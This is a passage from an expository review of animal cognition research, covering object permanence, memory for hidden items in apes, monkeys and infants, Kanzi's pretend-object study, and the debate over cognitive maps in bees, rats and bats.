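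An animal may also prefer the last container somebody handled. Beran and Minahan's procedure controlled for this because the hand always continued to the end of the row, so an ape with this preference would have chosen the end cup every time and been right about one time in four. To control for the experimenter's gaze, they used two people in some of the later trials, in which the cups moved. One hid the food and then turned away, and the other, who had faced away during the hiding, presented the tray. The apes were right in 89% of these 150 trials and in 94% of the 250 ordinary ones. Unconscious cues may have helped a little in the ordinary trials, but the apes clearly did not need them.

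Trials in which a screen blocks the animal's view of the hiding, but everything else stays the same, are also useful. An animal that still beats chance is using something other than its memory to find the object, even if nobody has identified what.

### Why infants search in the wrong place

An adult hides a toy under cloth A and lets a baby find it, then repeats this a few times. Next, the adult hides the toy under cloth B while the baby watches. After a short wait, the baby often reaches for A. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and it is typical of babies between about eight and twelve months old. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who described it, thought that babies of this age do not yet conceive of an object as existing independently of what they do to find it.

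Whether babies make the A-not-B error depends heavily on how long they have to wait before reaching. In 1985 Adele Diamond reported that babies made the error after about two seconds at seven and a half months, but could wait about ten seconds at twelve months. If babies had no idea that hidden objects persist, a shorter wait should not help them. Diamond proposed that the baby has to remember the new place and also suppress a reach that has just worked several times. Some babies even look at B while they reach for A.

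In *Knowing in the Context of Acting* (1999), Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues produced the A-not-B error without hiding anything, by drawing babies' attention to one of two lids in plain view. Standing the babies up between the A trials and the B trials reduced the error. Both results suggest that much of the error comes from a habit of reaching in a particular way, so a baby who reaches for A may still represent the toy under B.

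Infants pass tests that measure looking at a much younger age than tests that measure reaching. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman reported the best-known example in *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985). Babies watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In one event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. Babies looked longer at the full swing, although they had already seen that movement many times. The natural explanation is that they still represented the box after the screen had hidden it.

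The gap in ages is partly because looking requires no planning and no suppression of an old habit, but that cannot explain the whole gap. In 1997 Yuko Munakata and colleagues trained seven-month-olds to retrieve a distant toy. The babies retrieved it more often from behind a transparent screen than from behind an opaque one. The action was the same in both cases, so the hiding itself seems to have been the problem. Munakata's group proposed that memory for hidden things strengthens by degrees, and that a weak memory may be enough for looking but not for reaching. This is plausible, since looking requires a baby only to notice that something is wrong, while searching requires the baby to recall the location unaided.

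Looking times may also lead researchers to credit babies with memory for hidden objects too early, because babies sometimes look longer for reasons unrelated to the box. Susan Rivera and colleagues found in 1999 that five-month-olds looked longer at the screen's full swing even when there was no box, perhaps because it contains more movement. Looking-time studies therefore need a control condition with the same movements and nothing hidden.

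### Remembering what was under the cup

Surprise can also show what an animal expected to find. In 1928 the psychologist O. L. Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under one of two cups. He then replaced the banana with lettuce behind a screen. His monkeys normally ate lettuce when they had seen him hide it. After the swap, the monkey went to the correct cup, reached for the food and stopped. She looked around and behind the cup, picked it up and examined it inside and out, and sometimes turned and shrieked at the people in the room. She usually left the lettuce where it was.

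A monkey that remembered only that the left cup held food would have eaten the lettuce. Tinklepaugh's result suggests that the monkey also remembered the kind of food. Elliott's experiment suggested the same for rats and bran mash, but those rats had ten days to learn what to expect, while this monkey had seen the banana once. The monkey's surprise is also evidence against its having found the cup by smell, since it would presumably have smelled the lettuce.

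Another explanation is that seeing the banana had spoiled the monkey's appetite for lettuce, whatever she remembered about the cup. To test this, an experimenter could show her a banana, put it away in front of her and then openly hide lettuce. If seeing a banana makes lettuce less attractive, she should refuse the lettuce here too, but she should have no reason to search the cup. Tinklepaugh reported that his monkey did search, which a spoiled appetite explains poorly.

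*Too Good to Be True* gives a reason for caution about calling the monkey disappointed. Its two rhesus monkeys turned their heads and eyes away when they saw an ordinary food pellet and then got a marshmallow, which they liked much better. Monkeys may react badly to any mismatch between the food they saw and the food they get. That would make the monkey's emotion hard to identify, but she would still need some memory of what she had seen to detect the mismatch.

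### When the container moves

A monkey can know that there is food on the left without connecting the food to its container. According to Beran and Minahan, Tinklepaugh (1932) put food into one of three containers that differed in size, shape and colour, then rearranged them while his monkeys watched. The monkeys kept choosing the place where the food had first been.

In Piaget's invisible displacement task, the experimenter moves an object while it is out of sight. The experimenter puts a toy into a small cup, takes the cup behind a larger container, leaves the toy there and brings out the empty cup. Anyone who sees that the cup is empty should then look behind the container. Various birds, cats, dogs, monkeys and apes have passed tests like this, but an animal could also pass by choosing the last container the experimenter touched. Natale and colleagues checked for this in 1986 by leaving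 the baited container alone and handling the one next to it. A Japanese macaque sometimes chose the empty container they had handled, but a gorilla never did.

Beran and Minahan avoided the problem by moving several cups at once. In one condition they hid food under one of three cups and rotated the tray by 180 degrees, so that the outer cups changed places and the middle one stayed put. In another, they swapped two cups, one of which always held the food. An ape that remembered only the food's original place would be right a third of the time after a rotation and never after a swap. The five apes were right in 183 of 200 rotation trials and 185 of 200 swap trials, and every ape was right on its first trial in each condition. Since the food always moved in the swaps, the apes could have learned to ignore the stationary cup. Guessing between the other two would then have made them right 50%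 of the time, but they did far better than that.

However, the apes may have solved the task by keeping their eyes on the right cup, which would hardly require them to remember the hidden item while the cups were moving. Beran and Minahan acknowledge that tracking the container does not require believing that the item inside still exists. The chimpanzee Lana's failure in a computerised version suggests that success depended on watching the container. She did well when the boxes stayed still but never reached the required level when they moved. She often looked around the room during the movement, and an ape that loses sight of the right box cannot work out afterwards where it went.

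Hiding two items makes it harder to succeed just by watching the right cup, since an animal cannot stare at two cups at once. Beran, Beran and Menzel (2005), in *Spatial memory and monitoring of hidden items through spatial displacements by chimpanzees*, hid one or two pieces of chocolate among three or five containers. When the containers stayed still, the chimpanzees remembered both places. After rotations, they found only one piece. An animal that follows a single cup with its eyes would be expected to do the same, but the result could equally reflect a limit on how many hidden locations a chimpanzee can mentally update.

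Carvajal and Krupenye (2025), in *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, had more success with Kanzi, who was by then 42. Two familiar caregivers hid behind two of three barriers. An experimenter showed Kanzi a photograph of one caregiver and asked where she was. He pointed to the correct barrier in 35 of 60 trials, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. In a second experiment, the barriers moved sideways with the caregivers still behind them, so that one barrier ended up where another had been. He chose correctly in 33 of 60 trials.

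The third barrier was there to stop him from succeeding by tracking one person and finding the other by elimination. If he tracked one person perfectly, he would be right whenever the photograph showed that person, which was half the time. The other half of the time, he would have to guess between the remaining two barriers. He would be right in three quarters of trials overall, and all his errors would be at the empty barrier. Only 7 of his 25 errors in the first experiment were there.

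His errors also show that he knew more about where people were than about which person was where. He pointed to an occupied barrier in 53 of 60 trials and chose the right person in 35 of those 53, when guessing between the two would have given about 26, so the evidence that he remembered identity is real but fairly weak. With a key and a spoon in place of the people, he was right in 25 of 60 trials when the barriers stayed still and 31 of 60 when they moved. Carvajal and Krupenye could not rule out that, when the barriers moved, he had remembered the empty one and guessed between the others.

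Their control for human cues was weaker than Beran and Minahan's. The person who asked the question had moved the barriers and could know the answer, and the only precaution was to keep still and look straight ahead. An assistant who did not know the correct answers scored the videos, which removes bias in the scoring but does not rule out cues Kanzi may have seen during the test.

### What, where and when

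Scrub jays hide food and come back for it days later. In *Episodic-like Memory During Cache Recovery by Scrub Jays* (1998), Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether the birds can remember what they hid, where, and when. The jays hid peanuts in one place and wax moth larvae in another, 120 hours apart, and could search for the food four hours after the second hiding. The larvae were then either 4 or 124 hours old, depending on which food they had hidden first. Jays prefer fresh larvae to peanuts, but after 124 hours the larvae have rotted.

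One group of jays had learned in earlier trials that larvae go bad. Another group had always found fresh larvae, because the experimenters replaced the old ones. In the tests, Clayton and Dickinson removed all the food before the birds searched, so that smell could not guide them. The birds that had learned that larvae go bad searched mainly for larvae after 4 hours and mainly for peanuts after 124 hours. The other birds searched for larvae after both delays.

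A bird might stop looking for old larvae simply because it has forgotten where they are, and the second group tests for this. Both groups had waited equally long and should have forgotten equally much, but only the birds with experience of rotten larvae switched to peanuts. However, whenever the larvae were old, the jay had also hidden them before the peanuts, so it could have followed the rule "look for larvae if you hid them last" without tracking how many hours had passed. The jay might also have judged the age of a memory by how faint it was. But if it uses faintness to estimate roughly how old the larvae are, and changes where it searches as a result, it does represent time in a crude way.

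Tomonaga and Kaneko cite a 2005 experiment in which Hampton and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a similar task. The monkeys remembered what and where but, unlike the jays, showed no sign of remembering when. Psychologists call the jays' memory "episodic-like" because they disagree about whether it matches human episodic memory, which is memory of personally experienced events.

The jays also had reason to expect a search, whereas people can often answer questions about things they never tried to memorise. Tomonaga and Kaneko tried to give four chimpanzees an unexpected memory test. The chimpanzees regularly did a search task in which they picked pictures out of a display on a touch screen. About once every nine days, a second screen followed, showing the picture they had just chosen and one that had not been in the display. They got no reward or feedback for either choice. They picked the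 picture they had just chosen in 77% of trials with one type of display and 85% with another, and did not favour the same pictures when these appeared later without the search task.

With so few tests and no rewards, the chimpanzees could hardly have learned to prepare for the question. In an earlier experiment, pigeons faced eight surprise questions in each of 24 sessions, so they may have come to expect them. But the chimpanzees' delay was only about a second, and of the two pictures they were offered, they had just seen only the one they had chosen. They may have picked whichever looked more familiar, as Tomonaga and Kaneko acknowledge.

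### Kanzi and the imaginary juice

In *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, Bastos and Krupenye (2026) asked whether an ape can keep track of an object that does not exist. They call the representation of such an object secondary, meaning that it is separate from the subject's representation of reality. For example, a child at a pretend tea party knows that all the cups are empty and also knows which of them has "tea" in it.

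In training, Kanzi had to point to whichever of two transparent bottles contained juice, and he was right in all 18 trials, according to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*. In the test, an experimenter put two empty transparent cups in front of him and pretended to fill both from an empty jug. She then pretended to pour one of them back into the jug and asked him where the juice was. Kanzi got no reward or feedback. He pointed to the cup that should still have held pretend juice in 34 of 50 trials (68%), according to Why Evolution Is True's *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (2026). ScienceBlog's *The Bonobo Who Can Pretend* adds that he got the first of these trials right.

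Kanzi might have believed that the cups contained real juice, so in the second experiment he saw one cup of real juice and one empty cup. The experimenter pretended to fill the empty cup and held the jug over the other without pouring, then asked Kanzi which he wanted. He chose the real juice in 14 of 18 trials. The third experiment repeated the first with an imaginary grape and two jars, and he chose the correct jar in 31 of 45 unrewarded trials.

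Bastos and Krupenye rule out several other explanations. Kanzi could not have learned the answers from rewards during the test, because there were none. He was not imitating the experimenter, who poured while he pointed. If he had preferred the last container she handled, he would have chosen the wrong cup, because that was the one she had pretended to empty. And if he had thought both cups in the second experiment held real juice, he should have chosen them about equally often.

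Kanzi was still wrong in almost a third of the pretend trials. Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026) quotes the animal-cognition researcher Antonio Osuna Mascaró, who attributes the errors to distraction. General inattention seems unlikely, because Kanzi scored about 99% on the rewarded trials with real food that were interspersed with the pretend ones. If he either knew the answer or guessed on each pretend-juice trial, a score of 68% would mean that he knew it on 36% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the other 64%. But an ape that followed some simpler rule only part of the time could get the same score.

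### Does "avoid the emptied cup" explain the results?

Daniel Povinelli, who objected to the chimpanzee competition experiments, is unconvinced by this study too. In Scientific American's *Do apes have an imagination?*, he suggests that Kanzi may just have recognised that the researcher had not touched one of the cups. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Apes Play Pretend?* describes it as the cup that experimenters had touched less recently, which fits the procedure better, since the experimenter had pretended to fill both. Povinelli thinks the study shows that Kanzi can follow complex interactions with people, but not what concepts he uses to do it.

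The psychologist Juan Carlos Gómez, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, proposes a related explanation. Kanzi had learned to point to containers with something in them. When two both looked empty, he may have chosen the one that nobody had turned over, in case it held something he could not see. Chimpanzees can choose by elimination in simple cases. Engelmann et al. (2022) found that chimpanzees performed above chance with two cups but not with three, and thought that something short of logical deduction best explained the results. Kanzi's test had two cups, so elimination might work there too.

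None of the three experiments rules out the possibility that Kanzi had learned a rule such as "avoid the cup that somebody has just emptied." He had seen people pour real drinks for four decades and could have learned the rule long before the study began, so neither the lack of rewards during the test nor his success on the first trial excludes it. The rule also predicts the correct choice in the grape experiment. It does not apply to the experiment with real juice, where nobody emptied a cup and Kanzi could choose the juice he saw. To use the rule, he would still have to remember which cup the experimenter had tipped, but that is a memory of a real event.

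A test can separate the explanations only if the correct cup is one that the experimenter has emptied at some point. The test could use three cups. In the refill trial, the experimenter pretends to fill the left and right cups. She tips the right one back into the jug, then the left one, and pretends to fill the left one again. Finally, she lifts the middle cup and puts it down. In the plain trial, she pretends to fill the left cup and then the right, tips out the right one, and again lifts the middle cup and puts it down. The positions would vary from trial to trial.

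| What the ape does | Refill trial | Plain trial |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps track of the pretend juice | left | left |
| Avoids the cup most recently tipped out | middle or right | left or middle |
| Avoids every cup that she tipped out | middle | left or middle |
| Chooses the cup touched least recently | right | left |
| Chooses the cup last "filled" | left | right |
| Chooses the cup touched last | middle | middle |

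Of these, only keeping track of the juice leads to the left cup in both trials. The ape should get no reward in either, and the person who asks the question should not have seen the pouring. An ape could still pass with a more complicated rule, such as "choose a cup that she filled, unless she has emptied it since". But that rule requires a record for each cup that changes to full when the experimenter pours and back to empty when she tips it out, which would be hard to distinguish from keeping track of the pretend juice. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue in *More rope tricks* that new versions of a task will never support strong conclusions about higher-order causal reasoning in chimpanzees, and Povinelli might say the same about pretence. The three-cup test would at least show whether Kanzi's rule was as simple as avoiding the emptied cup.

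Kanzi's preference for real juice over pretend juice does not fully show that he knew the pretend juice was imaginary, because an ape that thought the other cup might contain a little juice would also take the juice it could see. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* found that chimpanzees do take such uncertainty into account. They could take half a grape or try for a whole one, and how often they took the half depended on whether the whole grape could be under only one cup or under either of two. A similar test for pretence could let an ape choose between the pretend-filled cup and a small piece of dull but real food. An ape that knows the cup is empty should nearly always take the food, while one that suspects there is juice in it should sometimes take the cup.

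Other critics want to see an ape do the pretending. *Can apes play pretend?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that Michael Tomasello told the Associated Press he would need to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour water into a container. Paul Harris, a psychologist at Harvard, told Live Science that it would be a big leap to compare Kanzi with two-year-olds, who routinely drink from empty cups in play. Both are right that inventing a pretence takes more than following one. But a child or an ape could follow a pretence without starting one, so this standard is higher than the claim that Kanzi kept track of a pretend object requires.

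Kanzi died in March 2025, so further tests will need other apes. Few of them understand spoken questions as he did, and his upbringing among people may have given him the ability being tested or only made it easier to detect. According to ScienceBlog, researchers could borrow the looking-time method from research on babies. They would check whether apes that have never learned lexigrams look longer when an actor pretends to fill one cup and then pretends to drink from the other. As with the drawbridge, they would also need to rule out simpler reasons for looking longer, such as seeing the actor pick up a cup she had not touched before.

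## Testing whether an animal navigates by an inner map

In most of the hidden-object tests, the animal could see every possible hiding place when it made its choice. A honeybee at a feeder several hundred metres from its hive cannot see the hive, yet it flies home in a nearly straight line. A cognitive map would make this possible, but so would several simpler mechanisms. To tell them apart, researchers release the animal somewhere unexpected, block its usual path, or test whether it takes shortcuts between places it has only reached from elsewhere.

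### Getting home without a map

Path integration means keeping a running total of one's own distances and turns so as to know the direct way back to the start. If an animal travels a distance dᵢ in compass direction θᵢ on each leg of a trip, its position east and north of the start is

P = (Σ dᵢ sin θᵢ, Σ dᵢ cos θᵢ),

and the way home is −P. The animal does not have to remember anything it passed. It needs only a compass, which for bees and desert ants is the sun, and a measure of distance. Desert ants may count their steps, according to *Animal navigation without mental representation*, while a flying insect can use the speed at which the ground streams past its eyes. The weakness of the method is that errors add up. A bee whose heading is 5 degrees off will miss a hive 400 m away by about 35 m.

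The running total is itself an internal representation. The dispute about maps is over how much more than this an animal stores.

An animal can reach a goal without a map by heading for something it can see at or near the goal, or by following a known route, a series of landmarks with a learned response to each, such as turning left at the oak. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* shaped the modern debate, thought routes were quick to use but fragile, because losing a landmark or two can break the sequence. A map should still work when landmarks are lost, and should allow many different paths.

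View matching is the least familiar of the rivals. The animal remembers how its surroundings looked from a certain place while it faced a certain way, and later turns until the scene in front of it resembles that memory. Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, describe a way to calculate this. Treat the panorama as a ring of n pixels, with S the stored view and C the current one. For each possible turn φ, the mismatch is

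D(φ) = √( (1/n) Σ [S(i) − C(i + φ)]² ).

The animal turns to the direction in which D is smallest and sets off, without ever working out where it is. If it faced home when it stored the view, this will often send it roughly homewards from nearby places too, because distant trees and hills look much the same from all of them.

### A displaced bee in numbers

Suppose a feeder is 400 m east of a bee's nest. As the bee is about to leave the feeder, an experimenter shuts it in a dark box, carries it 300 m north and lets it go. The bee can't see the ground go by from inside the box, so its running total of its movements should still place it at the feeder.

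A bee using path integration flies 400 m due west, to a point 300 m north of the nest. A bee with a map can recognise that it is 400 m east and 300 m north of the nest. The direct route home is √(400² + 300²) = 500 m long and runs arctan(300/400) = 36.9 degrees south of west.

| How the bee finds its way | Released 300 m north of the feeder | Obstacle on the usual way home |
|---|---|---|
| Path integration | flies 400 m due west and misses the nest by 300 m | goes round it, then corrects for the detour |
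| Visible landmark | flies to the landmark | goes round it if the landmark stays in view |
| View matching | flies wherever the stored views lead | goes round it if the scene still looks familiar |
| Known route | searches until it meets a familiar stretch | searches, or tries another route it has learned |
| Cognitive map | flies 500 m, 36.9 degrees south of west | takes the shortest open way, even a new one |

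Path integration and a map are easy to tell apart here, but the other explanations can predict nearly the same flight as a map. If a tall tree stands at the nest and is visible from the release site, a bee that steers toward it will fly exactly the line that a map predicts. If the tree stands 100 m beyond the nest, the bee will fly 31 degrees south of west, only 6 degrees from the map's line. With view matching, a view stored at the feeder while facing home would send the bee roughly due west if everything in sight is far away, but views stored on earlier flights around the nest might lead it straight home.

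The direction in which the experimenter carries the bee matters too. If the bee were released 200 m further east instead of 300 m north, it would fly due west whether it used path integration or a map, and only the length of the flight would differ.

The same comparison works on migrating birds. According to *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, when researchers displace experienced migrants, the birds change course and head for their usual destination. First-time migrants keep to their original compass direction, like the bee that flies due west. The experienced birds must have some information about where they are, but that information need not be a layout of places.

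### Detours and the sunburst maze

In 1930, Tolman and Honzik trained rats in a maze with three paths to food. The rats came to prefer the shortest path, then the middle one, then the longest. The two shorter paths shared a final stretch. When Tolman and Honzik blocked that stretch, a rat that only followed its order of preference should have tried the middle path next. Most of the rats took the longest one instead, as if they knew that the block closed both the others. To do this, a rat has to represent which paths join, but it doesn't need to represent distances or directions.

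The sunburst maze, which Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish described in 1946, tested whether rats had learned the direction of food. Rats first learned to cross a round table and follow an alley through several turns to a food box. They made three runs a night for four nights. The experimenters then blocked the alley and attached 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. After exploring a little way down several paths, 36% of the rats chose the one that ended about four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Random choice would have led about 5.6% of the rats to pick that path.

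A lamp near the food box shone throughout training and was still there during the test. A rat that had learned to associate the lamp with food would choose the path towards it, even without a map. *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps* (Miller, 2021) says that for this reason researchers today would not accept the data as evidence of a map. Moving the lamp before the test would have distinguished between following the lamp and using a map.

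Path integration could explain the choice even without the lamp. A rat that had kept track of its turns and distances through the alley would have known which way the food lay from the table. The sunburst maze's poor replication record also suggests that the result itself is unreliable. In a 2013 study, Grieves and Dudchenko found that rats mostly failed to take a new shortcut unless they had been able to explore it beforehand.

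### Bennett's challenge

By the 1990s, researchers had credited rats, dogs, chimpanzees, birds, bees and people with cognitive maps. In *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (1996), the biologist Andrew Bennett argued that none of the evidence was conclusive. An apparent shortcut has at least three simpler explanations. The animal may have travelled that way before, it may be using path integration, or it may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and head for it. Bennett found no study that had ruled out both of the last two.

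Honeybees were the most disputed case. In 1986 James Gould reported that bees trained to visit two feeding sites, at the tips of a V with the hive at its base, could fly straight from one tip to the other. Several groups repeated the experiment and either failed to get the result or got it only when the bees could see prominent landmarks across the V. A bee at site A that recognises the trees near site B can fly towards them and then find the feeder in its usual way.

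Bennett made the same objection to Emil Menzel's well-known 1973 study of chimpanzees. Menzel carried each chimpanzee round a familiar enclosure while an experimenter hid food. When he later released the chimpanzee, it took shortcuts to the food rather than retracing the experimenter's route. It clearly remembered where the food was, but it could have walked towards a familiar landmark near each hiding place and recognised the exact spot on arrival.

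Bennett was right that the experiments had ruled out few other explanations. However, his survey found no clean demonstration of a map in humans either. Blindfolded people can complete the third side of a triangle after someone leads them along the other two, but path integration explains that. Since many people can sketch the layout of their town, the lack of a clean test is poor evidence that a species has no map. Clean tests were lacking mostly because it was hard at the time to know where an animal had been and what it could see.

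Some of the disagreement was also about what "map" meant. For Tolman, O'Keefe and Nadel, a map had to allow new shortcuts. The psychologist Charles Gallistel used the term for any record of spatial relations that an animal uses to plan its movements, so by his definition even an animal that follows fixed routes has one. Bennett thought the term had become so confused that researchers should stop using it.

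### The displaced honeybees

In the early displacement experiments, bees left the release site in the direction that would have been right from the place of capture, as path integration predicts. In 1990 two leading researchers on insect navigation, Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel, agreed in print that neither ants nor honeybees have a cognitive map. Dhein (2023) recounts that Menzel later changed his mind, while Wehner went on developing explanations that did not involve a cognitive map.

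The new evidence came from harmonic radar, which can track a bee carrying a tiny transponder for hundreds of metres. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the usual procedure in Menzel's group. The researchers catch a trained bee as it is about to leave the feeder, carry it in a dark box to another part of the area it has explored, and release it. The bee first flies the course that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then searches, changing direction many times. Finally, it flies several hundred metres straight to the hive, or first to the feeder and then to the hive.

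In the worked example, the bee would fly 400 m west, search around a point 300 m north of the nest, and then turn south. Path integration cannot explain that last turn, because the bee's running total already puts it at home. Menzel and colleagues reported in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005) that the straight flights began on all sides of the hive, too far away for the scenery around the hive or the feeder to guide the bees. They concluded that bees can set a course from anywhere in their familiar area and choose between at least two goals.

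In *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (2011), Cruse and Wehner built an artificial neural network to show how an insect might navigate without a map. The network combines path integration with separate landmark memories, and a motivation network helps determine which memory is active. Each memory could hold a home vector, the distance and direction home that path integration supplied on an earlier visit. A lost bee that recognises several landmarks can average their home vectors and follow the result.

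Averaging the home vectors of the landmarks a bee recognises works surprisingly well. Suppose the nest is at the origin, the bee is at b, and the average position of the landmarks it recognises is m. The average of their home vectors is −m, whereas the correct course is −b, so the bee will miss the nest by the distance between b and m. If the landmarks lie evenly around the bee, it flies straight home. If their centre is 40 m to one side of the bee, it misses by 40 m, which may be close enough to see the nest. A straight flight home therefore does not show whether the bee has a map or a set of separate vectors.

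Wehner's kind of explanation has a weak point, though, because it requires the bee's internal clock to be right. The bee uses the sun as a compass to follow its home vectors, and because the sun moves, it has to allow for the time of day. If its clock is wrong, every stored vector should lead it astray, but a course read off a map, relative to features on the ground, should be unaffected.

In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), including Gallistel and Menzel, tested whether bees navigate by an inner map by anaesthetising them for six hours, which slows or stops their internal clocks. In the first experiment, they released the bees on a flat field where the skyline varied by no more than 2 degrees, about the finest detail a bee can see. Control bees set off on an average heading of 322 degrees and anaesthetised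 bees on 24 degrees, a difference of 62 degrees.

An error of that size would take a bee far off course if it relied on its compass throughout. In the worked example, a bee with its compass turned by 62 degrees would first fly to a point about 690 m from the nest. If it then followed home vectors with the same faulty compass, it would miss the nest by about 710 m.

The clock-shifted bees first set off in the wrong direction, but 19 of the 24 got home, compared with 11 of the 13 controls. Cheeseman and colleagues found no difference in how long or how far the two groups flew after the initial wrong turn. In a second experiment, a row of bushes was visible from the release sites. Neither group set off in the wrong direction, and 10 of 12 clock-shifted bees and 7 of 8 controls got home.

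With so few bees, a lack of difference could be due to chance. Cheeseman and colleagues therefore calculated how much better the data fitted "no effect" than a specified effect. The first experiment favoured no effect by 3.54 to 1 when the alternative was that clock-shifting might do anything from nothing to stopping nearly every bee from getting home. The ratio was only 1.05 to 1 when the alternative was that it lowers the success rate by at most 20%, so the data cannot exclude a modest impairment. If the anaesthetic really shifted the bees' compass, the data do count against the home-vector explanation, which predicts large errors.

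Cheung and colleagues dispute that too. They suggest that the anaesthetic may have wiped out the running total, leaving the bees to find their way by sight from the start. The direction in which the clock-shifted bees should have flown happened to be the direction of the feeder they knew. At least 8 of the 24 bees in the first experiment, and 7 of the 12 in the second, flew that way first. Cheung and colleagues propose that the rest headed for the route between feeder and hive or for conspicuous features of the landscape. That is possible, but an explanation that allows so many targets would fit most departure directions, so the headings give it little support.

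Cheung and colleagues' main objection, a stronger one, is that the study by Cheeseman and colleagues tested only one alternative to a map. It had not ruled out view matching, which does not need a compass. Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the site from satellite maps and the published photographs. They then compared what a bee would see from two release sites with what it would have seen at the feeder while facing the hive. From both sites, the best match pointed close to the hive.

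But both of those release sites belonged to the second experiment. The flat field in the first experiment offered much less of a skyline to match. Menzel's group still relies on this point, and *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* attributes the bees' success to their having learned where structures on the ground were relative to the hive. Cheung and colleagues reply that a flying bee's view also includes the ground. So both sides think the ground could have guided the bees home, but they disagree about whether the bees used it to work out their position or just compared images.

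In a better experiment, researchers would photograph the surroundings at a bee's height and resolution before releasing any bees, and calculate which way view matching would send them from each possible site. They would then release bees only where that heading points well away from the hive. On the current evidence, displaced bees clearly have more information than a single running total, but the title's claim of proof is too strong.

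### Bats with a known history

Researchers studying wild animals face another of the problems Bennett raised, because they can't tell whether a shortcut is new without knowing where the animal has been. Two studies of Egyptian fruit bats, published together in *Science* in July 2020, dealt with this in different ways.

For *Cognitive map–based navigation in wild bats* (2020), Toledo, Shohami and colleagues tracked 172 bats over four years, totaling 3,449 bat-nights, and mapped the fruit trees in the area. The bats rarely wandered at random and mostly flew in long, straight lines to particular trees. Of 9,218 recorded flights, 397 were shortcuts, which TheScienceBreaker's *How does the bat find the tree with a cognitive map* defines as first direct flights between two places that the bat had previously reached only from elsewhere. The shortcuts were as straight as the other flights.

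The study by Toledo and colleagues is large, but its test of novelty is fairly weak. The bats were tracked for an average of about 20 nights each and had been flying around before they were tagged, so some of the 397 shortcuts may have been familiar routes that the tracking had not yet recorded. The team also moved bats to the edge of their foraging area, and these bats returned along new, straight paths. The team used simulations and analyses of the tracks to argue against strategies that do not involve a map.

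Harten, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *The ontogeny of a mammalian cognitive map in the real world*, avoided the problem of not knowing where an animal had already been by tracking 22 bat pups from their first flight outdoors. According to *Bats with maps?*, the team followed each pup every night for five months and counted a route as new if at least half of it lay more than 100 m from anywhere the pup had been. They recorded 246 shortcuts and "long-cuts" (direct returns from exploratory trips outside the home range). The pups headed for their targets from the start and flew almost as straight as on their regular routes, and random movement could explain hardly any of the flights.

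Harten and colleagues also checked several of the usual alternative explanations. How straight the bats flew did not depend on the wind, so they were probably not following a scent, although the team could not exclude it. Echolocation has too short a range to help, since a bat of this species can detect even a large tree only from within 50 m. The pups did not make the errors that path integration should produce, and Miller adds that many of the shortcuts neither started nor ended at the roost.

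This leaves sight, and Harten and colleagues think that the bats use the arrangement of distant landmarks to work out where they are and which way to go. Australian Friends of Tel Aviv University names the Azrieli Towers, a group of skyscrapers in Tel Aviv, as one of the landmarks by which the pups learned the city. Such landmarks are also the main reason to doubt that the bats use a map, because a bat could fly towards a tower near its goal without one. A high-flying bat may be able to see the same towers from anywhere in its range. From 200 m up, the horizon is about 50 km away, and the pups' home ranges averaged about 60 square kilometres, the area of a circle less than 9 km across.

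The definition of novelty does not remove this doubt, because a path 150 m to one side of an old one is new ground but looks almost the same from the air. The team filmed the panoramas with a drone from several points along the bats' routes, which is more than the bee researchers had done. Miller still thinks the pups may have steered by distant landmarks on some flights.

Flying towards a tower could explain all 246 flights only if a suitable landmark stood near every goal, which is unlikely because fruit trees grow in many places. View matching is harder to exclude. A bat could remember how the towers were arranged as seen from a particular tree, and steer to restore that view. It would probably have to correct its course, so the pups' straight flights count somewhat against this. On balance, the bat evidence for a map is considerably better than the bee evidence, mainly because the researchers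 knew where each pup had been.

A later experiment removed distant sights altogether. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats*, Goldshtein, Chen and colleagues studied Kuhl's pipistrelle, a bat that weighs about six grams. They caught 76 of the bats near their roosts and moved them to various points within 3 km, according to the Max Planck Society's *Echolocating bats use an acoustic cognitive map for navigation*. The bats could find their way over several kilometres by echolocation alone, though they did better when they could also see.

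Since echolocation works only at short range, these bats could not have been heading for a distant landmark. But the experimenters released them inside their home range, where they may have recognised the spot by its echoes and known a route from there. Or they might have stored a home vector for each place they recognised, as the insects do in Cruse and Wehner's model. The experiment is good evidence that the bats could tell where they were, but weaker evidence that they could work out a new route.

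### When stored vectors amount to a map

An animal that remembers more than one home vector could take shortcuts that none of the tests so far would tell apart from map use. Suppose the bee knows a second feeder, 300 m north of the nest. It has stored the position of the first feeder as (400, 0) and of the second as (0, 300). To fly directly from the first to the second, it needs only to subtract:

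(0, 300) − (400, 0) = (−400, 300).

That is 500 m, 36.9 degrees north of west. The bee gets there without recognising any landmarks or ever having flown that way.

Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, showed that bumblebees foraging on foot can transfer several vectors from path integration into long-term memory, keep them in parallel and recall them at a familiar place to get home. The researchers suggest that this could be the basis for shortcuts. A shortcut would also require the bee to subtract one vector from another, however. That is harder than recalling a vector, so the result does not show that bees can do it.

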